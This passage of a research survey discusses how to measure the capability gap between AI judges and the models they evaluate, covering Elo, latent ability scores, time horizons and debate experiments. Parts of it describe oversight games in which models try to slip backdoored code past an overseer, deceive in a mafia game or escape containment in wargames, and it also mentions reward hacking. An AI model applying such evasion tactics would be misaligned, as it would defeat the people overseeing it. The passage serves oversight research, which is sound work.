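The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly untrue. They chose it to see whether the simplest version would work, and it does reasonably well. Its predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component alongside general ability, which its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

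*Messier* (2026) fits a model of the same kind to the results of individual tasks instead of benchmark averages, and its ranking of 74 models has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The rankings agree well over a wide range of models, but a judge experiment often pairs two models that are close together, and many neighbouring models could be in a different order in the two rankings despite this correlation.

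Task-level data also let an experimenter select the tasks. *Messier* includes separate scales for programming and mathematics, which agree with Epoch's about equally well (0.85 and 0.84). For an experiment on judging code, a programming scale is a better choice than a general one. Task-level data avoid a problem with benchmark averages, too. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight in their fit without adding any information.

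Abilities are estimates, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses one ability number per model to build a price index for AI services, reports that some are much less certain than others. If the evaluated model's ability has a standard error of 0.15, the judge's has one of 0.05, and the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.16. A measured gap of 0.30 is then compatible with anything from zero to 0.6. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation on many random draws of plausible abilities and pooling the results. The same procedure would work for a degradation curve.

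It also pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models first priced in the same month. That makes sense for a price index, but here it would narrow the estimated gap between a judge and an evaluated model released in the same month.

A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a different index. *Frontier Lag* replaced Epoch's index with one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and its two main results kept the same sign.

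#### When the hard benchmarks run out

Latent scores postpone saturation, but they still depend on new, harder tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* investigates whether old tests still contain usable information. Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, and their transcripts record the difference.

The experiment used past models to simulate saturation, treating a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts from those questions and had to estimate each newer model's latent ability on the harder questions that remained. The most accurate method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. Across 16 newer models, its squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming each was as able as the average older model.

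Using this method in a judge-degradation experiment would be circular, because it relies on a language-model judge and the experiment tests whether such judges fail on stronger models. The method's pairwise judges from late 2024 did underestimate the first reasoning models of early 2025. An experimenter who relied on them would have recorded too small a gap just when the judges were falling behind the models. The method also needs reasoning traces, which providers of closed models do not consistently release. Hiding the traces roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science.

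### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the measure, times human experts on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% (*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). If the judge's horizon is one hour and the evaluated model's is eight hours, the gap is three doublings.

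A difference in time horizon is easier to picture than 0.88 units of ability. Ho and colleagues found that latent ability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. In their fit, the horizon is proportional to $e^{3.69\,C_m}$, so the ratio between two models' horizons depends only on the gap in their abilities. The gap of 0.88 between GPT-4o and GPT-5 implies that GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times as long.

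The scale needs new tasks as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Those tasks are largely software work with checkable answers. The time a person needs to do a task may also have little to do with how hard the result is to judge, since a program that takes a week to write may fail an obvious test in a minute.

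No published judge experiment appears to have used time horizons to measure its capability gap. The closest is a plan in METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, which are models that watch other models' behaviour. Time horizons would be a natural axis for those scaling laws.

Latent scores and time horizons are both biased towards work that is easy to check. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much as the headline measures suggest. People most need judges for those tasks, and a general score could overstate the evaluated model's lead on them.

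### The Elo formula

Elo ratings, which come from chess, replace the difficulty of a test with the strength of an opponent. If A has rating $E_A$ and B has rating $E_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}.$$

When A is rated 400 points below B, the exponent is 1 and A's chance of beating B is 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 100 points below, it is 36%. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions. Only the difference between ratings matters, so a rating of 1,300 can't be interpreted without the other ratings in the pool.

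An Elo gap is also a log-odds gap in different units. 400 Elo points equal 2.30 units of log-odds, so one unit equals about 174 points. The widest gap in the study by Elasky and colleagues, 2.46 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on logic puzzles, is therefore about 427 points. If the two models' successes were independent, Flash would have solved about 8% of the puzzles that only one of them solved.

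The best-known Elo-style ratings of language models come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits ratings to the votes, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough use of Elo ratings to measure oversight. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, the Houdini. Its 14 models played both roles against each other, apart from a few exclusions in particular games. Each model therefore has a Guard rating and a Houdini rating, both fitted to the same table of wins and losses. Its Chatbot Arena rating serves as a measure of general ability.

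The separate ratings for deceiving and detecting deception can show that a model is much better at one than the other, which a single rating could not.

Engels and colleagues then link general ability $g$ to the rating in each role with a line that is flat at both ends:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general rating of $g_1$, the model cannot play the game at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above $g_2$, it plays perfectly, as any competent player does at noughts and crosses. In between, each point of general rating adds $m$ points to its rating in the game. Tests on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy found all three phases. For the oversight games, a statistical criterion determined whether the data justified the flat parts or only a straight line.

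The four oversight games differ in how much each side gains from greater general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating | Overseen system's rating | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | Rises, and more steeply than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
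| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In the coding task, the overseen model won by producing a flaw that worked and escaped detection. Stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked. The overseer's detection rate for working flaws, which is what a judge-degradation experiment needs to measure, did not fall as the overseen model became more capable. The rise in rating therefore reflects programming skill, although it looks like the clearest case of a judge failing against stronger opponents. Engels and colleagues caution that the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

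#### What the success rates measure

The percentages in the table are not the success rates of a single judge. They come from *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, that model becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still, and so on until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall rate is the product of the steps:

$$P(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j,$$

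where $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning at step $j$. Engels and colleagues calculated this for chains of different lengths, using the fitted lines, and kept the length with the highest product.

Two invented cases show when a chain of steps helps. In both, each point of general ability adds one point of task ability for either side. If the sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together, so the chain is worse. If the overseer instead has a 400-point task advantage at equal general ability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two 200-point steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together.

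A single judge cannot do better than the published figure under the same fitted lines, and may do worse, because a one-step chain is always among the options. The product also does not show how well each judge performs, since a rate of 51.7% could come from one judge barely above chance or from two judges who are each right 72% of the time.

The debate figure also needs to be adjusted for chance. A debate has two possible answers, so a judge that guesses at random is right about half of the time, and 51.7% is barely better. Guessing isn't guaranteed to succeed that often in the other games, so the table does not show that oversight by debate is five times as effective as oversight in the wargame. The Elo formula doesn't account for guessing either. It predicts that a weak enough judge will almost never be right, even in a debate, where the judge could be right about half of the time by guessing.

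The 14 models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points. All of the 400-point figures are therefore extrapolated from the fitted lines, beyond any gap that was tested.

#### From a general gap to a judge's chances

We can infer little about oversight from a gap in general ratings until we know how quickly each system's task rating rises with its general rating. Suppose the overseer and the overseen system have equal task ratings when their general ratings are equal. If the overseen system then gains 400 general points and the overseer doesn't change, the gap in their task ratings depends on how much those 400 points raise the overseen system's task rating.

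| Task points gained per general point | Task-rating gap | Overseer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% |
| 2 | 800 | 1% |

With the same gap in general capability, the overseer's chance of success can be even or close to zero. A paper that reports only the Arena gap between its judge and its evaluated model omits the quantity that determines the result.

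There is a further difficulty when the two slopes differ. Write $g$ for the overseer's general rating and $\Delta$ for the general gap. Let $m_G$ and $m_H$ be the slopes for overseer and overseen, and let $a_G$ and $a_H$ be the points where their lines start. On the sloping parts of the lines, the task-rating gap is

$$E_H - E_G = (a_H - a_G) + m_H\,\Delta + (m_H - m_G)\,g.$$

The last term disappears only if the slopes are equal. Otherwise, two pairs with the same general gap have different chances depending on how capable the overseer is. In debate, $m_H$ is close to zero, so the gap drops out almost entirely and the judge's own ability decides the outcome. If an experimenter held the debaters fixed, used weaker and weaker judges and plotted accuracy against the gap, accuracy would fall as if the widening gap were the cause. Using stronger debaters instead would widen the gap just as much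 but leave accuracy unchanged. It is therefore better to vary both the judges and the debaters, and to report both ratings as well as the difference.

The formula also helps explain why the overseer's success rate in Wargames, 9.4%, is the lowest of the four even though the slopes favour the overseer. If the overseen system's rating hardly changes with its ability, the size of the gap can have little effect on the success rate. The low rate probably reflects a starting overseer that is poor at the game against any opponent.

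### Ratings for debaters

Other debate studies use Elo ratings to measure how often a debater persuades the judge instead, including when it has to defend the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and Kenton and colleagues had models debate each other and gave the win to the debater the judge sided with.

A model's persuasiveness can change while its knowledge stays the same. Both studies included debaters that generated several arguments and submitted the best one, which can earn a model a higher rating than submitting its first attempt. A model may also have the knowledge to answer correctly but argue for the answer badly.

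A debater's Elo rating also depends on the judge that picked the winners. If a judge favors arguments in the style of its own model family, debaters from that family gain points, and a different judge might rank them lower. When the same judge supplies both the debater ratings and the accuracy figures, its biases affect both.

Kenton and colleagues report that debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts on a range of tasks, though the effect was more modest than in earlier work. This is consistent with the flat line for debaters in the study by Engels and colleagues, because the two ratings measure different things. In that study, the debating side scores when the judge picks the wrong answer. The same model argues both sides, so any gain in persuasiveness strengthens the arguments both for and against the truth. Kenton and colleagues' debaters score whenever they win, whichever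 side they are on. Experimenters can use a debater rating to study how a judge copes with more persuasive arguments, but it should not stand in for the capability gap.

### How far to trust Arena ratings

Arena voters have the same weakness that judge-degradation experiments study. They vote for the answer they prefer, which may be the better-written one. When neither the voter nor the model points out the errors, two strong models can split the votes evenly even though one is right more often. Ratings near the top would then bunch together and understate the capability gap. Engels and colleagues call the ratings an imperfect but reasonable proxy for general ability. They suspect that some of the scatter among weaker models in their counting game arose because the ratings reflect human preference.

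The ratings are precise, with 95% intervals for the 14 models mostly within six points either way. But this only means that more votes of the same kind would give nearly the same ratings.

#### Circular results and copied opponents

Elo gives each model a single rating, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, all three models get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing instead of the actual 75%.

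Adding an exact copy of C makes the predicted result between A and B less accurate, because B now has another opponent that it usually beats and A has another that it usually loses to. Fitting the formula to the four players puts B 88 points above A and predicts that B will beat A 62% of the time, although neither model has changed and A still wins 75% of their contests.

Real pools contain many near-copies because developers release several versions of a model. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify repeated and similar competitors as a complication for ratings and propose a method that copies cannot distort. An experimenter who uses Elo can still compare the predicted and observed win rates for each pair. Large differences between them show that a single rating per model does not describe the results.

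#### The Leaderboard Illusion

Some distortions come from how Chatbot Arena has operated. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of its contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained to the organisers about how seldom the site showed them. The paper discloses this, and much of its evidence consists of counts.

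"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The version on the leaderboard also might not match the public one, so a researcher could run one model and cite the rating of another.

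Access to the votes and prompts was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they trained a model with different proportions of such data, raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set resembling the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that gain equals about 200 Elo points, or three-quarters of the span in the study by Engels and colleagues.

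The experiment shows what training on Arena data can do, but not how much of it each provider did, so it doesn't justify subtracting 200 points from any rating. The four highest-rated models that Engels and colleagues used were closed models from OpenAI and Google, and most of the lower-rated ones were open-weight. If the leading providers' ratings are inflated, the horizontal axis is stretched and the true slopes are steeper than the fitted ones.

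Removing models can also distort rating gaps. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, whereas the official list named only 47. The rating model requires contests that link all competitors under similar conditions. A model that left early faced different opponents and prompts from one that arrived later, and the difference between their ratings may partly reflect that. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of the quiet removals, and researchers often choose such models as weak judges because they can keep running the same version.

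### Choosing among the measures

An outside measure is most useful alongside the solve-rate gap, because it lets readers compare experiments. A latent ability score built from the same domain is usually the best choice, provided the analysis accounts for its uncertainty. Role-specific ratings are the only measure in the table that captures how well a model oversees, but the experimenter has to run the games first.

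| Measure | Needs | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank or single benchmark score | A published score for both models | The benchmark tests the same skill as the experiment | Differences near the floor and ceiling; for ranks, all distances |
| Latent ability score | Overlapping results on many benchmarks | One number describes a model's ability | Specialised strengths; progress on work that is hard to check |
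| Time horizon | Human completion times and many model runs | Tasks that take people longer are harder for models | Most work outside software; how hard an output is to judge |
| Chatbot Arena rating | Very many votes from the public | Voters prefer the more capable model, and results are not circular | Errors that voters overlook; effects of private testing and unequal data |
| Overseer and overseen ratings | Games between many pairs of models | One number describes skill in each role | The score that guessing would earn; why a side won |
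| Debater rating | Debates between models and a judge to decide them | Persuasiveness is one skill that carries over between opponents | What the debater knows; how another judge would have voted |

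## Creating a gap: weaker models, withheld information and non-expert judges

Researchers have made judges weaker than the evaluated model by using a smaller or older model, hiding a document, taking away tools or time to reason, or recruiting people who don't know the subject. Hiding a document creates an *information gap*, because the judge sees less than the evaluated model does. Using a smaller model creates a *skill gap*, because the judge sees the same material but can do less with it. A technique that helps a judge overcome one kind of gap may do little for the other.

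### Ways to weaken a judge

| Weaker judge | Disadvantage it imitates | What it leaves out | How easily its size can be adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older model | Less knowledge and weaker reasoning together | How people judge | Only in jumps, from one existing model to the next |
| Hidden document | Not having facts that the evaluated model has | Differences in reasoning | Easily, by showing more or less of the text |
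| Fewer tools, less reasoning, smaller budget | A reviewer who is rushed or badly equipped | Knowledge that no amount of time would supply | Easily, in tokens, words or tool calls |
| Non-expert or hurried people | The position of a human supervisor | An evaluated model that outperforms every expert | Time easily, expertise hardly at all |

Using a smaller model as the judge comes closest to the case that motivates these experiments, because a smaller model is weaker in many ways at once. Some of these weaknesses are unrelated to judgement. For example, in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the smaller judge ran out of context window (the amount of text a model can take in) when it tried to ask many questions.

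When a document is hidden from the judge, the same model can serve as both expert and judge, so the document accounts for the whole gap. Khan and colleagues recommend this design partly because it let them use their most capable model as the judge. Weaker judges had given confusing results because trivial features of an argument easily misled them.

Limiting a judge's reasoning is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened the judge in a training experiment by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The judge's verdicts were then more reliable when a critic challenged the proposed solution, and more reliable still when the proposer could answer the critic. With the normal judge, the proposer's answer had brought no advantage. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that letting their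 judges reason before answering made no difference or lowered accuracy, so switching off reasoning would not have weakened those judges. They suspect weak judges that reason for themselves disregard the better reasoning in the debate.

Experimenters can limit human judges' time to the second, but they cannot control what the judges already know or believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had a view. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy and 8.6% after debate. An experiment built on an unfamiliar story cannot produce this sort of error, because the judge starts with no opinion about it. Carro and colleagues combine several ways of weakening the judge, keep the debater the same throughout and report how accurate each type of judge was before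 any debate.

### Hidden stories

Much of the early evidence comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Some readers had 45 seconds with a text, and others had unlimited time. The dataset labels as hard the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. The first debate experiments on QuALITY, with one or two turns of argument, did not significantly help human judges.

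Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge hard questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of them in quotations that the software certified as genuine.

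The quotations gradually close the gap, and an endless debate would reveal the entire story. Michael and colleagues therefore deducted 0.05 from the judge's score for every extra round, on a scale where a 50-50 guess scored −1 and full confidence in the right answer scored 0. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 fooled judges in only 13% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants.

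Khan and colleagues then used stronger models as debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. They tested both human and model judges.

| Judge and experts | No story, no help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5%, estimated |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 80% | 78% | About 92.5%, estimated |
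| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more, estimated |
| Model judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The outer columns show how much the handicap cost the judge, and Khan and colleagues use them to express how much of that loss a protocol repairs:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy with the story} - \text{accuracy without help}}.$$

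For the model judge, debate recovered about 62% of the gap and consultancy about 13%. The figure for human judges is much less certain. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the story. They took a ceiling of 89% from the QuALITY paper and expected the true value to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%. The unaided score of 60% also comes from a separate run on 24 questions, while the main test used 47.

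The model's low score in consultancy reflects the weakness of that judge more than that of consultancy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the judge far too exploitable because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Given its 54% accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 94% of correct answers and rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), kept the hidden stories but trained a better-calibrated judge, whose stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Debate was again the only protocol in which stronger experts made the judge significantly more accurate.

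It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from debating. Khan and colleagues ran versions in which the experts could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. So a good part of the help came from giving judges passages of the story they couldn't see, with a guarantee that the passages were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a guarantee, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

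### Nine tasks and two kinds of gap

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit of debate depends on withholding information from the judge. They turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and drew 128 questions from each.

| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
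| Nothing hidden | MMLU exam questions; GSM8K school mathematics; PrOntoQA logic puzzles; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods; GPQA without the explanation | Only skill and knowledge |
| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | Only skill and knowledge |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants in three rounds. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5. The next table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. If a question came with a text, the judge answering alone did not see it. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

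| Judge | Text hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, and on the image task debate made no significant difference to it (p = 0.11).

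Debate helped every judge except the weakest when a text was hidden from them, but it did not clearly help any of them when nothing was hidden. The one favourable result without hidden text is weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing four judges would require a p-value of about 0.0125 or less. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helps little or not at all when the only gap is in skill.

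Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but that is a lower bar because an assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The comparison therefore partly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. All four judges, even Gemma 7B, which was much weaker than the debaters, did better when they could read the hidden text themselves than with any protocol.

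The judges' mistakes suggest why the two gaps behave differently. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. A quotation can supply a missing fact to a judge that is able to use it, but pointing out a flaw doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether the objection is right.

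Part of the difference may come from how much room the judge has to improve. A judge that has to guess about a story can gain over 40 points, while a judge that already answers most exam questions correctly can gain only a few. The two versions of GPQA come closest to separating the possible causes, because they use the same questions. But the explanation in the hidden-text version also tells the debaters the right answer, so the versions differ in more than what the judge can see.

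Khan and colleagues had seen the same split on a smaller scale. When GPT-4 debated MMLU questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone. They attributed this to the judge's limited ability to weigh arguments and suggested trying again with newer models. Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 without withholding information, and debate showed statistically significant gains over consultancy in three of their five pairings, so debate can help even when the gap is only in skill.

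A hidden-text experiment tests whether a capable judge can make up for missing facts, while a smaller-model experiment tests whether a judge can assess reasoning that it could not have produced. The results belong on separate degradation curves, because a single curve would make accuracy appear to depend on the size of the gap when part of the change came from switching between kinds of gap.

### Taking away a calculator

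In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) created a gap in tool access by giving a calculator to some of the arguing models but not to the judge, GPT-4o mini. They used 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

They also object to judging a protocol by the judge's accuracy, since a judge that believes everything looks accurate whenever the evaluated model is usually right. Their alternative, the *agent score difference* (ASD), measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

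$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that it gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that one. If $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the score is 0.29. If the judge always accepts the answer a model argues for, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero.

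To compute their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. If the judge gives binary verdicts instead of probabilities, the score equals 2(TPR + TNR − 1), which is balanced accuracy rescaled to run from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
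| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest, and the judge did much worse when questioning a consultant than when answering alone. But the gap was narrow. The judge's unaided score of 1.24 means that it already gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%. This rose to about 85% in the debates where both sides argued simultaneously.

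The missing calculator probably contributed little to even this narrow gap. The prompt used to generate the wrong answers specified conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong number, because a model with a calculator would rarely make arithmetic errors. A calculator does not reveal conceptual mistakes. The judge's main disadvantage was more likely being a weaker model than the ones arguing. To measure the calculator's effect, the experimenters would have needed to run the same judge with one.

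### Training the judge changes the gap

Training the judge can also shrink the gap between two models or change its effect. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, another experiment posted on LessWrong, revisited the skill gap with trained judges. It used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and reduced each question to the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one.

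Each judge trained on 500 debates together with the correct answers. For comparison, a "blind" copy of the same model trained on the same questions and answers without the debates. Both were then tested on 1,000 new questions.

| | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, no debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
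| GPT-4o debaters choosing the best of four drafts | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Both trained judges gained about six points from the best debates, but an untrained GPT-3.5 judge never reached the blind judge's accuracy, whichever model was debating. This supports Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions and not to judge debates. But the comparison is a little unfair to the untrained judge, because the blind judge had trained on the same kind of question.

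A GPT-4o mini judge gained 4.7 points from debates between copies of itself and 6.3 points from standard GPT-4o debates, so the benefit depended only partly on having stronger debaters. A GPT-3.5 judge gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself but about four points from GPT-4o debates, so the debaters' extra ability mattered for that judge.

The training data also mattered. Judges trained on debates between models of mixed ability did not improve, presumably because they learned to ignore the arguments. A commenter worried that a judge trained on GPT-4o debates would do worse with other debaters just because their style was unfamiliar, which would look like an effect of the debaters' ability. The post's author replied that an untrained judge ranked the debaters much the same way.

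Training can also close the gap between generations of models. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from human debates, after which it judged as well as Claude 2.1, which had previously been better. When they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning, its accuracy fell. A model's published benchmark scores don't reflect such training, so an experimenter who trains a judge should measure the gap again afterwards, using a blind copy trained on the same questions.

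### Checking that the handicap worked

A handicap counts only if it makes the judge less accurate on the experiment's tasks. Checking this takes two extra runs of the same judge on those tasks, one with the handicap and one without, and neither with consultants or debaters. The difference in accuracy between the runs is the size of the handicap. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the evaluated model's shows whether a gap remains between the two models.

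*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define its problem. It assumes that unaided accuracy rises with capability and that the judge is less capable than at least one of the two models advising it or, in a stricter version, than both. The paper uses these assumptions in a mathematical argument, but experimenters can test them for any particular judge with unaided runs.

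How to run the judge without the handicap depends on how the experimenter weakened it. The second run restores a hidden document or missing tool, or gives similar people more time if the original judges were hurried. A smaller model has no unrestricted version, so the closest equivalent is to put the stronger model in the judge's place, as Elasky and colleagues did with their larger Qwen model. If the experiment asks the judge to accept or reject outputs, both runs should use that task and report balanced accuracy.

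On questions with two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. If the judge scores 50% without the text and 92% with it, the text supplies nearly everything the judge needs. If the scores are 85% and 92%, the judge hardly needs the text, and the experiment has little gap to study. If they are 50% and 55%, the judge can't answer even with the text, so its main problem is a lack of skill.

#### When the judge already knows

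A judge may remember the document that the experimenter has hidden. The QuALITY stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. That was harmless in their experiment, because GPT-4 only debated and had the full text anyway, but they warned that it could be a problem if a model were the judge.

Khan and colleagues used models as judges and checked whether they remembered the stories. Without the story, the judges scored 48%, which is what guessing would produce, so the questions alone did not lead them to recall it. The check is incomplete, since a quotation in a debate might still trigger a memory that the question did not.

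Other questions can be answered without the document. Kenton and colleagues note that a language model probably knows many of the facts behind BoolQ's questions about Wikipedia articles. The wording of the answer options can also reveal which one is correct. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study scored 60% without seeing the story, ten points above chance, although they had almost certainly never read it. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their confidence before each debate, and in 91% of cases it lay between 45% and 55%. These ratings show that the judges felt they were guessing, but accuracy is the better check because it measures how often they were right.

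Selecting questions can also create a misleading gap. QuALITY's hard questions are the ones that one group of hurried readers got wrong, and some of those readers were unlucky. A fresh group would probably do better on the same questions. The unaided run should therefore use the experiment's own judges instead of the scores used to select the questions.

#### When more information makes things worse

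*limited verification can hurt debate oversight* invented three worlds, each with a page of political and economic history, so that models could not answer from memory. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about these worlds and could read the relevant page. The judge, either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, could not read the page but could ask another model a limited number of times whether it supported a statement. The number of checks was meant to control the size of the information gap.

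| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, errors | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B, errors | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not run |

One or two checks made both judges less accurate. The increase in errors is clear for the larger judge but closer to noise for the smaller one, whose results come from three debates per question. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors arose because the checking model wrongly rejected a true or nearly true statement, which discredited the honest debater. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors arose because the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant and counted it in the dishonest debater's favor. The run with 20 checks covered only 39 debates.

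The amount of information a judge receives is a poor measure of the gap. An experimenter who plotted accuracy against the number of checks would conclude that a narrower gap made judging worse, even though an unreliable fact-checker was part of the cause.

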